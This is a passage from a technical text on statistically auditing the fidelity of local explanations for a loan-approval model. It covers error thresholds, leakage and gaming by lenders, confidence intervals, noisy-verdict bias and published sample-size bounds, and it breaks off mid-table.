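When the explanation may serve as evidence in a dispute, the threshold might be as low as 2%, and the minimum number of validation points per region must then be higher. In a region with 30 points, a single disagreement gives an estimated error of 3.3%, so the explanation passes only if there are no disagreements. An explanation with a true local error of 1% would fail about a quarter of the time. The region needs at least 50 points for an explanation to pass with one disagreement.

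A low local error can also be too easy to achieve. Suppose the model approves 43 of the 45 people in B's region. A rule that approves everyone would make two errors, exactly as many as B's rule. Burger's "Target-Model Skill" measures how much better an explanation does than such a reference. With classes coded as 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{reference}}}$$

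where the two $L$s are the local errors of the explanation's rule and of the reference. B's rule has a skill of 0 despite its pass. If the model rejects 18 of the 60 people in A's region, approving everyone there would produce 18 errors, so A's rule has a skill of 0.5 despite its fail. Neither figure changes the verdict, but both help to interpret it. In Burger's half-moons experiment, where the reference was a constant probability, average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and only 0.26 close to the explained point. The auditor should choose the reference without looking at the validation points, as Burger did by calculating his constant from the data used for fitting. If the reference makes no errors, the skill is undefined.

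A strict threshold also gives the provider a reason to shrink its regions. Dasgupta and colleagues computed two anchors for one Adult record. At a threshold of 5%, the broad anchor would fail and the narrow one, which applies to less than a quarter as many people, would pass. At 10%, both would pass. An auditor who tightens the threshold should therefore also set a minimum region mass.

The threshold applies to a single explanation. The auditor also needs a limit for the failure rate, such as "no more than 5% of explanations may fail", and should set both before seeing any results. The auditor can also report the failure rate at other thresholds, as long as everyone knows in advance which one counts. For example, A's explanation would pass at a threshold of 20%, and B's would fail at 4%.

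### Several classes, probabilities and amounts

The loan audit has two classes, but disagreements can be counted the same way with any number of classes. If the model can approve an application, reject it or refer it to a loan officer, a disagreement is any validation point on which the rule and the model give different outputs. The auditor may need to reconsider the threshold, because guessing is wrong 75% of the time with four equally common classes, compared with 50% with two.

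Some explainers give a separate score for each class. The multi-class version of the explainer by Khadka and colleagues turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the auditor can take the most probable class as the rule's prediction. Other explanations cover only one class, such as approval, so the auditor has to merge the model's other outputs into "not approved" before comparing them with the explanation's predictions. The audit then cannot test whether the explanation separates referrals from rejections.

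Some mistakes may matter more than others. The auditor can give each pair of classes a penalty between 0 and 1 and average the penalties instead of counting disagreements. If six of A's nine disagreements are between "approve" and "refer", with a penalty of 0.5, and the other three are between "approve" and "reject", with a penalty of 1, the total is 6 out of 60, or 10%. A's explanation would then pass. Because the penalties can change whether an explanation passes, the auditor has to set them at the same time as the threshold.

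For models that output probabilities, the auditor can convert both outputs to classes, but this discards information. Burger notes that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same class at a cut-off of 0.5. A rule that gives 0.51 where the model gives 0.99 would count as correct, while one that gives 0.49 where the model gives 0.51 would count as wrong. This is acceptable if applicants only ever learn whether the lender approved them. If the probability also sets their interest rate, the size of the gap matters, and the auditor can average the squared gap instead:

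$$L_{\text{sq}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mu}\left[\left(g_x(x') - s(x')\right)^2 \;\middle|\; x' \in R_x\right]$$

where $s(x')$ is the model's probability for applicant $x'$ and $g_x(x')$ is now the rule's probability.

Burger connects this measure to the Brier loss, which scores a forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The calculation assumes that the model's probability $s$ is the true probability of the event. A forecast of $g$ then has an expected loss of $(g-s)^2 + s(1-s)$, and the model's own forecast has an expected loss of $s(1-s)$. The squared gap $(g-s)^2$ is therefore the extra expected loss from using the explanation in place of the model.

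A threshold for the share of disagreements can't be reused for squared gaps, because a squared gap of 0.10 corresponds to a typical difference of about 32 percentage points. Taking the square root puts the error back on the scale of the probabilities. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports fidelity as a root-mean-square error. In Burger's tests on the Adult data, LIME's average squared gap was 0.01718 with its own sampling method and 0.00642 when he fitted its rules to complete records from the neighbourhood. The square roots are about 13 and 8 percentage points. With its own sampling, 18% of LIME's outputs on held-out records were below 0 or above 1. The squared gap still measures distance for these outputs, but the Brier interpretation no longer applies because they aren't probabilities.

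Khadka and colleagues and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) both use $R^2$, another common measure. It is one minus the ratio of the rule's mean squared error to the variance of the model's outputs in the region. A perfect rule scores 1, a rule that does only as well as always predicting the model's average output scores 0, and a worse rule scores below 0. In Khadka and colleagues' tests, LIME scored 0.026 on one neural network trained on the Covertype forest data, barely better than always predicting the average.

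It is better to base the verdict on the root-mean-square error and report $R^2$ as a measure of skill, because $R^2$ also depends on how much the model's probabilities vary within a region. Suppose the probabilities in one region have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the rule is 0.02 too high everywhere. Its $R^2$ is $1 - 0.0004/0.0001 = -3$, although no applicant would notice the error. If the standard deviation in another region is 0.30 and the rule's typical error is 0.15, its $R^2$ is 0.75, although the error is more than seven times as large.

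For a model that predicts an amount, such as a credit limit, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest the mean squared difference. One extreme case can dominate it. If a rule misses the model's limit by 100 for 59 people and by 10,000 for one person, the root-mean-square error is about 1,295, which is far from the error for any of them. The auditor can instead fix a tolerance, say 500, and count a disagreement whenever the gap is larger. The local error in this example is then 1/60, or 1.7%, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. This count doesn't reflect the size of the one large miss, so it helps to record the largest gap as well.

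### Keep validation data away from the explanations

In his Adult experiment, Burger separated the data properly by training the model on 60% of the records, fitting the local rules to neighbours from that same 60%, and scoring the rules on a different 20%. If the provider has instead fitted its rules to the validation points, or chosen among rules by their errors on those points, the estimated local errors and the failure rate will both be too low.

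A provider who knew which of the 60 points in A's region produced the 9 disagreements could also move the region's income limit slightly so that four of them fell outside. The explanation would then pass, with 5 disagreements in 56 points (8.9%). To prevent this, the auditor can collect the explanations before drawing the random split. If the auditor picks the 200 applicants before requesting their explanations, the provider can take special care over those 200.

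A good way to detect a leak is to test the rules on records created after the provider issued the explanations. If the rules disagree with the model on 5% of older validation points and 12% of newer ones, the provider may have used the older ones. A change in the model or in the mix of applicants could produce the same gap, so the auditor has to check for those too.

If the explainer is randomised, a provider could also rerun it and submit whichever version fits the validation points best. When Burger repeated LIME's fit with a fresh draw from the same local records, the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 8% of cases. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest treating a randomised explainer as fixed by a single random seed, the number that determines all its random choices. If the provider has to record the seed, the auditor can ask it to regenerate a few explanations and check whether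 they match. The audit should in any case use the explanation that the applicant received.

Repeat applications cause a subtler leak. Suppose a region contains 27 applications from other people, with three disagreements, and three earlier applications from the audited applicant. The rule will almost certainly be right about the applicant's own three, which lowers the estimated error from 11.1% to 10% and turns a fail into a pass. Matching customer numbers across the two parts of the data exposes such cases, and keeping all of a person's applications in the same part prevents them.

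The model's decisions on its own training records are valid labels, but a model that has memorised odd outcomes may behave less regularly on those records than on new ones. This would usually make local errors look too high. The auditor can check for this by comparing disagreement on training records with disagreement on later applications.

### Draw both parts from the right population

The two parts of the data have different uses, so a bad sample affects them differently. The audited points determine which explanations count towards the failure rate. Suppose explanations fail for 30% of rejected applicants and 10% of approved ones, and the lender rejects 40% of all applicants. The overall failure rate is 18%. If the sample comes mostly from people who complained, and 80% of the sample was rejected, the measured failure rate will be 26%.

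The validation points determine the mix of people within each region, so a poor sample can push the local error up or down. Artificial inputs are an extreme case of a poor sample. Khadka and colleagues fitted their rules to one set of generated neighbours and scored them on another, which separates fitting from scoring but doesn't test the rules on real people. In one of Burger's tests, about 73% of the artificial records made by adding random noise to Adult records were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. If an explanation agrees with the model on such records, that isn't evidence that the two agree on actual applicants.

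The auditor can catch many sampling problems by comparing the sample's approval rate, date range and distribution of each important feature with the lender's overall figures. The two parts of the sample should also resemble each other. If the approval rate is 60%, a random split into 200 and 1,800 would produce a difference of ten percentage points less than 1% of the time, so a difference that large probably means the split wasn't random. These checks work only for features the auditor can see, which is why a random draw from the full archive is much safer than a sample that looks representative.

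### Freeze the model and the explainer

If the lender retrains its model during the audit period, the validation labels come from two models. Suppose A's rule disagrees with the old version on 7% of her region. The new version reverses 16% of the decisions there, all of which the rule had predicted correctly, so the rule's error on the new version is 23%. If half the validation points come from each version, the expected error is 15%, and an explanation that was acceptable for the model it described now fails. Retraining normally biases the measured error upward like this, because the provider made the explanation for only one of the versions.

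The simplest safeguard against an unnoticed change of model is a version number on each decision. Without version numbers, the auditor can sort the disagreements by date. In A's region, there might be 2 among the 30 earlier decisions and 7 among the 30 later ones. In a single region that difference could easily be chance, but the same jump across many regions would suggest a new model. So would identical applications that received different decisions.

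Human decisions can contaminate the labels in a similar way. If loan officers overrule the model on 5% of applications and the archive records only the final decision, a perfectly faithful rule will appear to have a local error of about 5%. The auditor should ask for the model's logged output and check how often it differs from the final decisions.

A change to the explainer can bias the result in the provider's favour. A lender that expects an audit might switch to a more careful explainer for the files it hands over, which would make the failure rate lower than the one its customers experienced. The auditor can check for this by collecting explanations that customers have kept and requesting the same ones from the lender. If they differ, the lender has either changed its explainer or never fixed the random seed.

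## How certain the reported failure rate is

The regulator found that 27 of the 150 decided explanations failed, a failure rate of 18%. Another audit of the same lender, with 2,000 different files, would probably give a different figure, because it would audit different applicants and check each explanation against different people. Auditing more points reduces some of this uncertainty, but the rest shrinks only with more validation points. The 50 undecided explanations add further uncertainty that no confidence interval covers.

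### Too few audited points

If all 150 verdicts were correct, the only uncertainty would come from auditing a sample of explanations instead of all of them. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual textbook version, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 11.9% to 24.1%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval contains the true value erratically often, even in cases that textbooks call safe. For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative, the Jeffreys interval. With $\hat F$ for the observed failure rate, $n$ for the number of decided explanations and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

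$$\frac{\hat F + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat F(1-\hat F)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 27 failures out of 150 audited explanations, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 12.7% to 24.9%. At this failure rate, halving the width of a Wilson or Wald interval takes about four times as many audited points. The choice of interval matters more when failures are rare. If none of 20 explanations fails, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

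### Noise inside each region

The verdicts themselves can be wrong, because each rests on a small sample of the people in a region. In a region with 30 validation points and a threshold of 10%, an explanation fails if the rule and the model disagree on four or more. If the true local error is $p$, the chance of that is

$$\Pr[\text{fail}] = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{30}{j}p^j(1-p)^{30-j}$$

For a true local error of 5%, the chances of zero, one, two and three disagreements are 21.5%, 33.9%, 25.9% and 12.7%. They add up to 93.9%, so this acceptable explanation fails about 6% of the time. An explanation with a true local error of 15% should fail, but it passes about 32% of the time. The same calculation for other cases gives these chances of failing:

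| True local error | 30 points | 60 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 8% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% | 35% | 39% | 42% |
| 15% | 68% | 82% | 90% |
| 20% | 88% | 97% | 99% |

As the row for 8% shows, if every explanation had a true local error of 8%, the true failure rate would be zero, but an audit with 30 to 60 points per region would report around 20%. This should worry the regulator, and the Wilson interval does not account for it because its calculation assumes that every verdict is correct.

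The regulator can also compute a Wilson interval for each local error. Applicant A's explanation failed with 9 disagreements in 60, which gives an interval of 8.1% to 26.1%. Applicant B's passed with 2 in 45, which gives 1.2% to 14.8%. Both intervals contain the 10% threshold, so neither verdict is secure. With 60 points, an interval lies entirely above 10% only with at least 11 disagreements, and entirely below it only with at most one. The regulator could therefore also report how many explanations clearly fail, clearly pass or are too close to the threshold to call. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's guarantee similarly allows either verdict for local errors within a chosen band around the threshold.

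To estimate a local error near 10% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 140 validation points in the region. That figure uses the normal approximation, $n = 1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 / 0.05^2$. Hoeffding's inequality gives a more cautious answer. For the average $\hat p$ of $n$ independent observations that each lie between 0 and 1, with expected value $p$,

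$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat p - p| > t\,\right] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting $t = 0.05$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 738 points. The inequality holds for every sample size and every true error, which makes it convenient for proofs, but it does not account for errors near 10% varying less than errors near 50%. With 30 points, it guarantees only that the estimate is within 25 percentage points of the truth.

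### Why the mistakes need not cancel

Wrongful fails raise the reported rate and wrongful passes lower it, and the two cancel out only by chance. If each region has 30 points, and 90% of explanations have a true local error of 5% while the rest have 15%, the true failure rate is 10% but the audit reports 12.3% on average. The reported rate is too high because good explanations are so common that wrongful fails outnumber wrongful passes. If the two kinds of explanation are equally common, the true rate is 50% and the audit reports 37% on average.

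Banks face the same problem when they estimate how often a portfolio of derivatives will lose more than a given amount. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, analysed the standard method, which simulates many market scenarios and then runs further simulations inside each one to estimate the portfolio's average loss there. A scenario corresponds to an audited point, a simulation inside it to a validation point in the region, and the loss to the local error. Their formula for the bias, translated to the audit, is

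$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\,\frac{d}{du}\Big[h(u)\,u(1-u)\Big]_{u=\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of validation points in each region and $h$ is the density of true local errors across explanations. If $h$ falls steeply at the threshold, more explanations lie just below it than just above, and the audit overstates the failure rate. Doubling $N$ halves the bias. Adding audited points leaves it unchanged.

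The formula assumes that estimated losses vary smoothly, but disagreements come in whole numbers. If the share of explanations with a local error above $u$ is $(1-u)^{19}$, then 13.5% exceed 10%. The reported failure rate would average 19.4% with 39 points in every region, but 12.9% with 30. In both cases an explanation fails if it has at least four disagreements, which is more likely among 39 points than among 30.

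Gordy and Juneja remove most of the bias with a jackknife, which compares the full result with results from parts of the data. For each explanation, the auditor would compute a verdict $a$ from all the points in the region (1 for a fail, 0 for a pass) and verdicts $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the two halves, then average

$$2a - \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2}$$

over all explanations. In their example, with a true probability of 1% and 32 simulations per scenario, the jackknife cut the bias from 0.09 percentage points to about −0.003, and the standard deviation rose by 23%. For an audit, rounding can spoil it. In the example with 13.5% true fails, 70 points per region would give 13.4%, which is almost right. Halves of 35 points would give 16.6%, so the jackknife would "correct" the result to 10.2%.

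### Estimating the spread of true local errors

The 150 estimated local errors contain more information than the 27 fails. If every explanation had a true local error of 8% and every region held 60 points, chance alone would give the estimates a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If the regulator observes a standard deviation close to that, most of the fails are probably due to chance. If it is 6 percentage points instead, subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points for the true local errors, so some explanations are much worse than others.

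Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) developed this idea in *Learning Populations of Parameters* for coins with unknown biases. Suppose many coins are each flipped twice, and a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice, and half land once each on heads and tails. Two flips reveal little about any one coin, but the combined results show that almost all the coins are fair, since biased coins would land the same way twice more often. In the audit, each explanation corresponds to a coin and each disagreement to a flip that lands heads.

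They measured accuracy by the earth mover's distance, the average distance the estimated biases would have to move to match the true ones. With $t$ flips per coin, the raw estimates have an error of order $1/\sqrt{t}$, however many coins there are. Matching the first $t$ moments (the averages of the biases, their squares, their cubes and so on) reduces this to order $1/t$ if there are enough coins, and no method can guarantee an error below $1/(4t)$. The number of coins needed grows quickly with $t$, because their error bound has a term that grows as $3^t$ and shrinks only with the square root of the number of coins. With 30 validation points per region (so $t = 30$), no audit could collect enough explanations.

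Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, offer a more practical method. With $X_i$ disagreements among the $N_i$ validation points for explanation $i$, the auditor looks for the distribution $Q$ of true local errors that makes the observed counts most likely:

$$\hat Q = \arg\max_Q \sum_i \log \int_0^1 y^{X_i}(1-y)^{N_i-X_i}\,dQ(y)$$

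A computer can search over weights on a grid of local errors, such as 0%, 0.5%, 1% and so on. The estimated failure rate is the total weight above the threshold. The method needs no tuning, and Vinayak and colleagues proved that its error is of the best possible order when the coins greatly outnumber the flips per coin. Their proof allows the flips per coin to grow to roughly the 2/9 power of the number of coins, or about 3 flips for 150 explanations. The regulator can still run the method on regions with 30 to 60 points, but without that guarantee.

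A small earth mover's distance also doesn't ensure an accurate failure rate. Suppose the threshold is 10%, every true local error is 9.9%, and every estimated error is 10.1%. The distance is tiny, but the estimated failure rate is 100% instead of 0%. The distance equals the area between the true and estimated curves of failure rate against threshold, so the curve as a whole is more reliable than any single point on it. This is a good reason to publish the curve alongside the failure rate at the chosen threshold.

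The estimated spread can also improve the estimates for individuals. With an average local error of 8% and a true standard deviation of 4.9 points, a standard Bayesian calculation would lower A's estimate from 15% to about 12.7%, assuming the true errors follow a beta distribution.

### Undecided explanations

The reported 18% failure rate holds for all 200 explanations only if the 50 undecided ones fail as often as the others, which is doubtful. An explanation is undecided because few others resemble the applicant or because the explanation covers a narrow region. Explainers may use narrow regions where the model is hard to describe. The undecided explanations could then fail more often than average, or less often if the narrowing worked.

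If all 50 explanations without verdicts would pass, the failure rate among the 200 audited explanations is 27/200, or 13.5%; if all 50 would fail, it is 77/200, or 38.5%. These bounds describe only the 200 applicants in the sample. To allow for sampling error, the regulator can take the lower end of the Wilson interval for 27/200 and the upper end for 77/200, which widens the range to between 9.4% and 45.4%. Both ranges assume that the 150 verdicts are correct.

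Even a range this wide is enough to answer some questions. If the lender's limit were 40%, the sample would meet it however many of the undecided explanations failed. If the limit were 20%, the sample would meet it only if at most 13 of the 50 undecided explanations (26%) failed, and the regulator would have to argue that this was so.

Lowering the minimum count would narrow the bounds but make the verdicts noisier. Applicant C has only 12 validation points, so few that an explanation with a true local error of 5% would fail 12% of the time, and one with a true local error of 15% would pass 44% of the time.

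### Verdicts that share validation points

The regulator uses the same 1,800 validation points to check every explanation. If a typical region contains 60 of them, each point lies in about seven of the 200 regions on average, so one unusual decision by the model can change several verdicts. In an extreme case, all 150 decided explanations have the same region and the same rule. The reported failure rate is then either 0% or 100%, with a narrow Wilson interval, even though the audit has tested only one distinct explanation.

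Once the validation sample is fixed, verdicts on randomly chosen applicants are independent. The Wilson interval therefore correctly describes how far 18% may be from the rate that this validation sample would give for all decided applicants. A different validation sample would give a different rate, and the interval leaves that out. If any two verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the failure rate becomes

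$$\frac{F(1-F)}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

With 150 verdicts, a correlation of only 0.02 between verdicts makes the variance four times as large. The audit is then about as precise as one with 38 independent verdicts, and the interval widens to roughly 9% to 33%. Auditing 1,000 explanations with the same validation points would only match the precision of 48 independent verdicts, and auditing even more could not raise that number above 50.

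Repeating the audit on 100 random splits of the 2,000 files, for example, and averaging the results removes the luck of a particular split, but it requires explanations for nearly all the files. The 100 results are not independent, because every split uses the same 2,000 people. Dividing their standard deviation by ten would therefore make the average look far more certain than it is.

Resampling, or bootstrapping, estimates the total uncertainty better. The regulator draws 200 points with replacement from the 200 audited points and, separately, 1,800 with replacement from the 1,800 validation points. Each repetition has to use the same resampled validation set for every region to preserve the dependence between verdicts. After 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the failure rates estimates the standard error. If several applications come from one person, the regulator should draw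 or omit them together. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), an audit of reasoning in language models, similarly resampled the 24 clusters that contained its 576 paired observations.

Resampling doesn't correct the bias from noisy verdicts and can make it worse. A resampled validation set contains only about 63% of the original records, some of them several times, so its local errors are noisier than the original estimates. The regulator should therefore use the resamples to set the interval's width, not its centre. Resampling also can't show how the undecided explanations would have performed, or replace applicants missing from the archive.

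### How to divide the data

Gordy and Juneja also worked out how to divide a computing budget between scenarios and the simulations inside them. The variance of the error shrinks with the number of scenarios, and its squared bias shrinks with the square of the number of simulations per scenario. The best number of scenarios grows as the 2/3 power of the budget, and the best number of simulations per scenario grows as the 1/3 power. In one example with a budget of 1,024 simulations, the best split was more than 165 scenarios with fewer than six simulations each.

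An auditor should not copy this by accepting regions with six validation points. In the standard bank simulation, each scenario needs its own simulations, so the total is the number of scenarios multiplied by the number of simulations in each. In an audit, each validation point counts toward every region that contains it, so the number of records needed is only the number of audited points plus the number of validation points. Some newer simulation methods also share samples. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) reuses simulations from one scenario in another by reweighting them. The auditor needs no weights, because a person who falls in two regions is a valid draw from both.

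Sharing saves data, but it also means that noise in the validation sample doesn't average out over more audited points. With $m$ audited points and $v$ validation points, a rough model of the squared error is

$$\frac{F(1-F)}{m} + \frac{c}{v} + \left(\frac{b}{v}\right)^2$$

where $c$ reflects the noise that verdicts share and $b$ the bias. In a large audit, the last term becomes negligible and the best ratio of $m$ to $v$ settles at a constant. An auditor who obtains ten times as many files should therefore enlarge both parts, instead of putting most of the new files into one of them.

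For the regulator's 2,000 files, a split of 500 and 1,500 might be better than 200 and 1,800 if the lender can easily supply the extra explanations. If about 75% of the explanations are still decided, the Wilson interval narrows from about six percentage points either side to about four. A's region would hold around 50 validation points instead of 60, and B's around 38 instead of 45. However, regions with 30 to 35 points under the old split would typically drop below the minimum count, leaving a few more explanations undecided.

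Gordy and Juneja save further effort by running a few simulations in each scenario and adding more only where the first estimate isn't well below the threshold. A regulator with access to the whole archive could similarly request more files for regions where the result is close to the threshold. The regulator has to fix the stopping rule in advance, or it could keep adding files until the verdict looked right.

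### When rules and checks use the same sample

Some explainers, such as MAPLE, fit all their local rules to one finite sample of real records, giving more weight to those near the explained input. The rules may match that sample better than they match new people. Nagarajan and Li, with two colleagues, bounded the difference. They pick a person from the population, take an explanation given to someone nearby, and measure the squared gap between its prediction and the model's output for the first person. For a sample of $m$ records, their bound on the average gap is, with high probability,

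$$\text{gap on new people} \le \text{gap on the sample} + O\left(\rho_S\,\mathcal{R}\,\ln m\right)$$

The factor $\mathcal{R}$ measures how flexible the local rules are, and for simple rules it typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The factor $\rho_S$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they are all identical and $\sqrt{m}$ if they are completely separate, in which case the bound is useless. In a simple setting where each neighbourhood covers a thirtieth of the population, $\rho_S$ is about $\sqrt{30}$. With 1,800 records, each neighbourhood then contains about 60, and $\rho_S/\sqrt{m}$ is about $1/\sqrt{60}$. Apart from the logarithm, the extra term therefore depends on the number of records in each neighbourhood, which also limits the precision of an audit.

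The bound can't replace held-out data. Its constants are unspecified, so a provider can't calculate how much to add to the error on its own sample. It also requires the model and the neighbourhoods to come from separate data, and it becomes trivial in high dimensions, where neighbourhoods hardly overlap. It applies to the average over all explanations, which limits the failure rate only loosely.

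The bound does predict that overfitting will be worst in small neighbourhoods. Nagarajan and Li's team trained neural networks on several standard regression datasets, fitted explanations to half of the test data and checked them on the other half. The explanations matched the first half better, and on most datasets the difference shrank as the neighbourhoods grew. Widening the neighbourhoods always raised the error on the first half, but over some ranges it lowered the error on the second. A provider that picks the neighbourhood size that best fits its own sample will therefore tend to make the neighbourhoods too narrow, which also leaves the auditor with fewer validation points in each.

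## How much data the audit needs

An auditor can check whether an audit is feasible before comparing any rule with the model. A region of mass $\lambda$ holds about $\lambda n$ of $n$ validation points, so the auditor needs about 3,000 points to expect 30 in a region with a mass of 1%. Because the count varies from sample to sample, 3,000 points give only about an even chance of getting at least 30, and 4,000 raise that chance to about 96%.

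This check requires explanations for some applicants and the inputs of many others, but no decisions by the model. For each explanation, the auditor counts the inputs inside the region and divides by the total number of inputs to estimate the region mass. Dividing 30 by that mass gives the number of validation points to collect. Applicant C's region, for example, held 12 of the regulator's 1,800 validation points, a mass of about 0.67%, so the regulator would need about 4,500 to expect 30 there. For all 200 audited applicants, the result might look like this:

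| Points in region | Explanations | Estimated region mass | Validation points to expect 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 150 | 1.7% or more | 1,800 or fewer |
| 15 to 29 | 20 | 0.8% to 1.6% | 1,900 to 3,600 |
| 3 to 14 | 18 | 0.2% to 0.8% | 3,900 to 18,000 |
| 0 to 2 | 12 | 0.1% or less | 27,000 or more |

Twice as many validation points would give roughly 170 verdicts instead of 150, and ten times as many would give roughly 188. The lower rows are imprecise, though. A region that holds three of the 1,800 points could have a mass from 0.03% to 0.5%, and one that holds none could have a mass of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

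A pilot with perhaps 50 explanations and 1,000 inputs is often enough to show whether nearly all the regions are empty. If they are, the auditor can avoid requesting thousands of decisions that would produce almost no verdicts.

### What the published guarantee requires

The count shows how many verdicts the audit can reach, but not how close the reported failure rate will be to the true one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved a guarantee about this, their Theorem 4.2, which has three tolerances. The auditor allows a relative error of $\epsilon_1$ in the threshold and an error of $\epsilon_2$ in the failure rate, and accepts a probability $\delta$ of missing even this target. A reported rate $\hat F$ counts as accurate if

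$$F_{\gamma(1+\epsilon_1)} - \epsilon_2 \;\le\; \hat F \;\le\; F_{\gamma(1-\epsilon_1)} + \epsilon_2$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\epsilon_1 = 0.5$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.1$, the audit may or may not count explanations with a local error between 5% and 15% as high-error, and the rate it reports can be off by another ten percentage points. This standard is loose. For example, if 12% of explanations have a local error above 15% and 30% have one above 5%, any reported rate from 2% to 40% counts as accurate.

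For an explainer with locality $\lambda$, `simple_audit` meets the standard with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the sample size is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. To prove this, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider what could go wrong. The audited points might be unrepresentative, a region might hold too few validation points, or the points in a region might give a misleading local error. Their appendix contains a formula for each problem, with natural logarithms throughout.

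The number of audited points is

$$m = \frac{61}{\epsilon_2^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\delta}$$

This is enough for the sample to contain about the right shares of explanations above, inside and below the band around the threshold. The number of validation points in each region is

$$k = \frac{1}{2\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}\,\ln\frac{176}{\epsilon_2\delta}$$

With that many, the estimated local error is almost certainly within $\gamma\epsilon_1$ of the truth, so an explanation above the band very rarely passes and one below it very rarely fails. The total number of validation points is

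$$v = \frac{k}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{88k}{\epsilon_2\delta}$$

which makes it very likely that any given region holds $k$ of them.

The proof then has to combine the verdicts, which is awkward because they all rely on the same validation points, so many can be wrong at once. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg make each mistake so unlikely that the expected share of mistaken verdicts is tiny. They then apply Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity seldom exceeds a large multiple of its average. This limits the actual share of mistakes, no matter how the mistakes are related.

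For the tolerances above, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a locality of 1%, the formulas require about 33,400 audited points, 2,094 validation points in each region and 3.65 million validation points in total. With regions of mass 10%, the total would fall to 365,000. If the regulator ran the algorithm with $k = 2{,}094$ on its 1,800 validation points, every explanation would be undecided.

### Why the guarantee is so cautious

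Much of the 3.65 million comes from a shortcut in the proof. To ensure a region gets $k$ points, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg cut the validation sample into $k$ blocks, each large enough that it almost certainly contains at least one point from the region. The average block then contains about 17 such points. By direct calculation, about 228,000 validation points would be enough to give a 1% region 2,094 points with the same near-certainty.

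The figure of 2,094 is itself high because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and because using Markov's inequality requires the chance of a misleading local error to be below about one in 17,600. The number of audited points is also high, because the proof divides the tolerance of ten percentage points into 11 parts and estimates each share to within one part, or 0.9 percentage points. Estimating a single share to within ten percentage points takes fewer than 200 audited points, even with Hoeffding's inequality.

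For planning, an auditor could accept verdicts that are correct about 95% of the time on any explanation outside the band. That takes about 160 points per region, or around 18,000 validation points if each region has a mass of 1%. About 400 audited points would then keep the sampling error within five percentage points. The total is about 1/200 of what the guarantee requires, but the guarantee no longer holds because the verdicts share validation points.

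The formulas also overstate how much more data a stricter threshold requires. Lowering $\gamma$ from 10% to 2%, with the same $\epsilon_1$, multiplies $k$ by 25, to about 52,000. Under the normal approximation used earlier for a single local error, the number of points needed rises only from about 140 to about 750.

### A limit that applies to every auditor

A cleverer algorithm might manage with much less data. It need not judge explanations one at a time, since weak evidence from thousands of regions can add up, as with the coins that each land only twice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's Theorem 4.1 limits how far any such method can go. For any auditor, there is a model and an explainer with locality $\lambda$ for which the reported failure rate is inaccurate at least a third of the time if the sample size is at most

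$$n = \frac{1}{2592\,\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-8\epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = \max(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2)$$

(One line of the appendix omits the $\epsilon$ in front of $\lambda$, but the theorem and a later step of the proof include it.) Both the limit and the guarantee grow almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

An auditor needs several points in the same region, as a small example shows. Suppose an explanation fails when its local error exceeds 15%. One explainer's local errors are all 10%, so none of its explanations fail. Another's are 0% for half its explanations and 20% for the rest, so half fail. With one validation point per region, both explainers' rules mispredict the model's output on 10% of the points, so the auditor can't tell the explainers apart, however many regions the audit covers. With two points per region, the rule is wrong on both points in 1% of the first explainer's regions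 and 2% of the second's, so a large enough audit can tell them apart.

One point per region reveals only the average local error, while two also reveal the average of its square. In general, $t$ points per region reveal only the first $t$ moments of the local errors, so two explainers are harder to tell apart when their errors share more moments.

The proof constructs such a pair. In terms of the loan example, it divides the population into tiny boxes and gives everyone in a box the same explanation, that applicants in this box are approved. A coin toss selects one of two lists of error rates. Each box then draws a rate from that list at random, and the model rejects about that share of the applicants in the box, scattered over many smaller boxes inside it. With a threshold of 10% and both tolerances at 0.02, the lists are:

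| List | Local errors below the threshold (%) | Local errors above the threshold (%) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 2.9, 4.6, 6.2, 7.9, 9.6 | 11.2, 12.9, 14.6, 16.2, 17.9, 19.6 | 50% |
| B | 1.2, 2.9, 4.5, 6.4, 7.6 | 10.4, 10.4, 13.2, 14.4, 16.3, 17.9, 19.6 | 58% |

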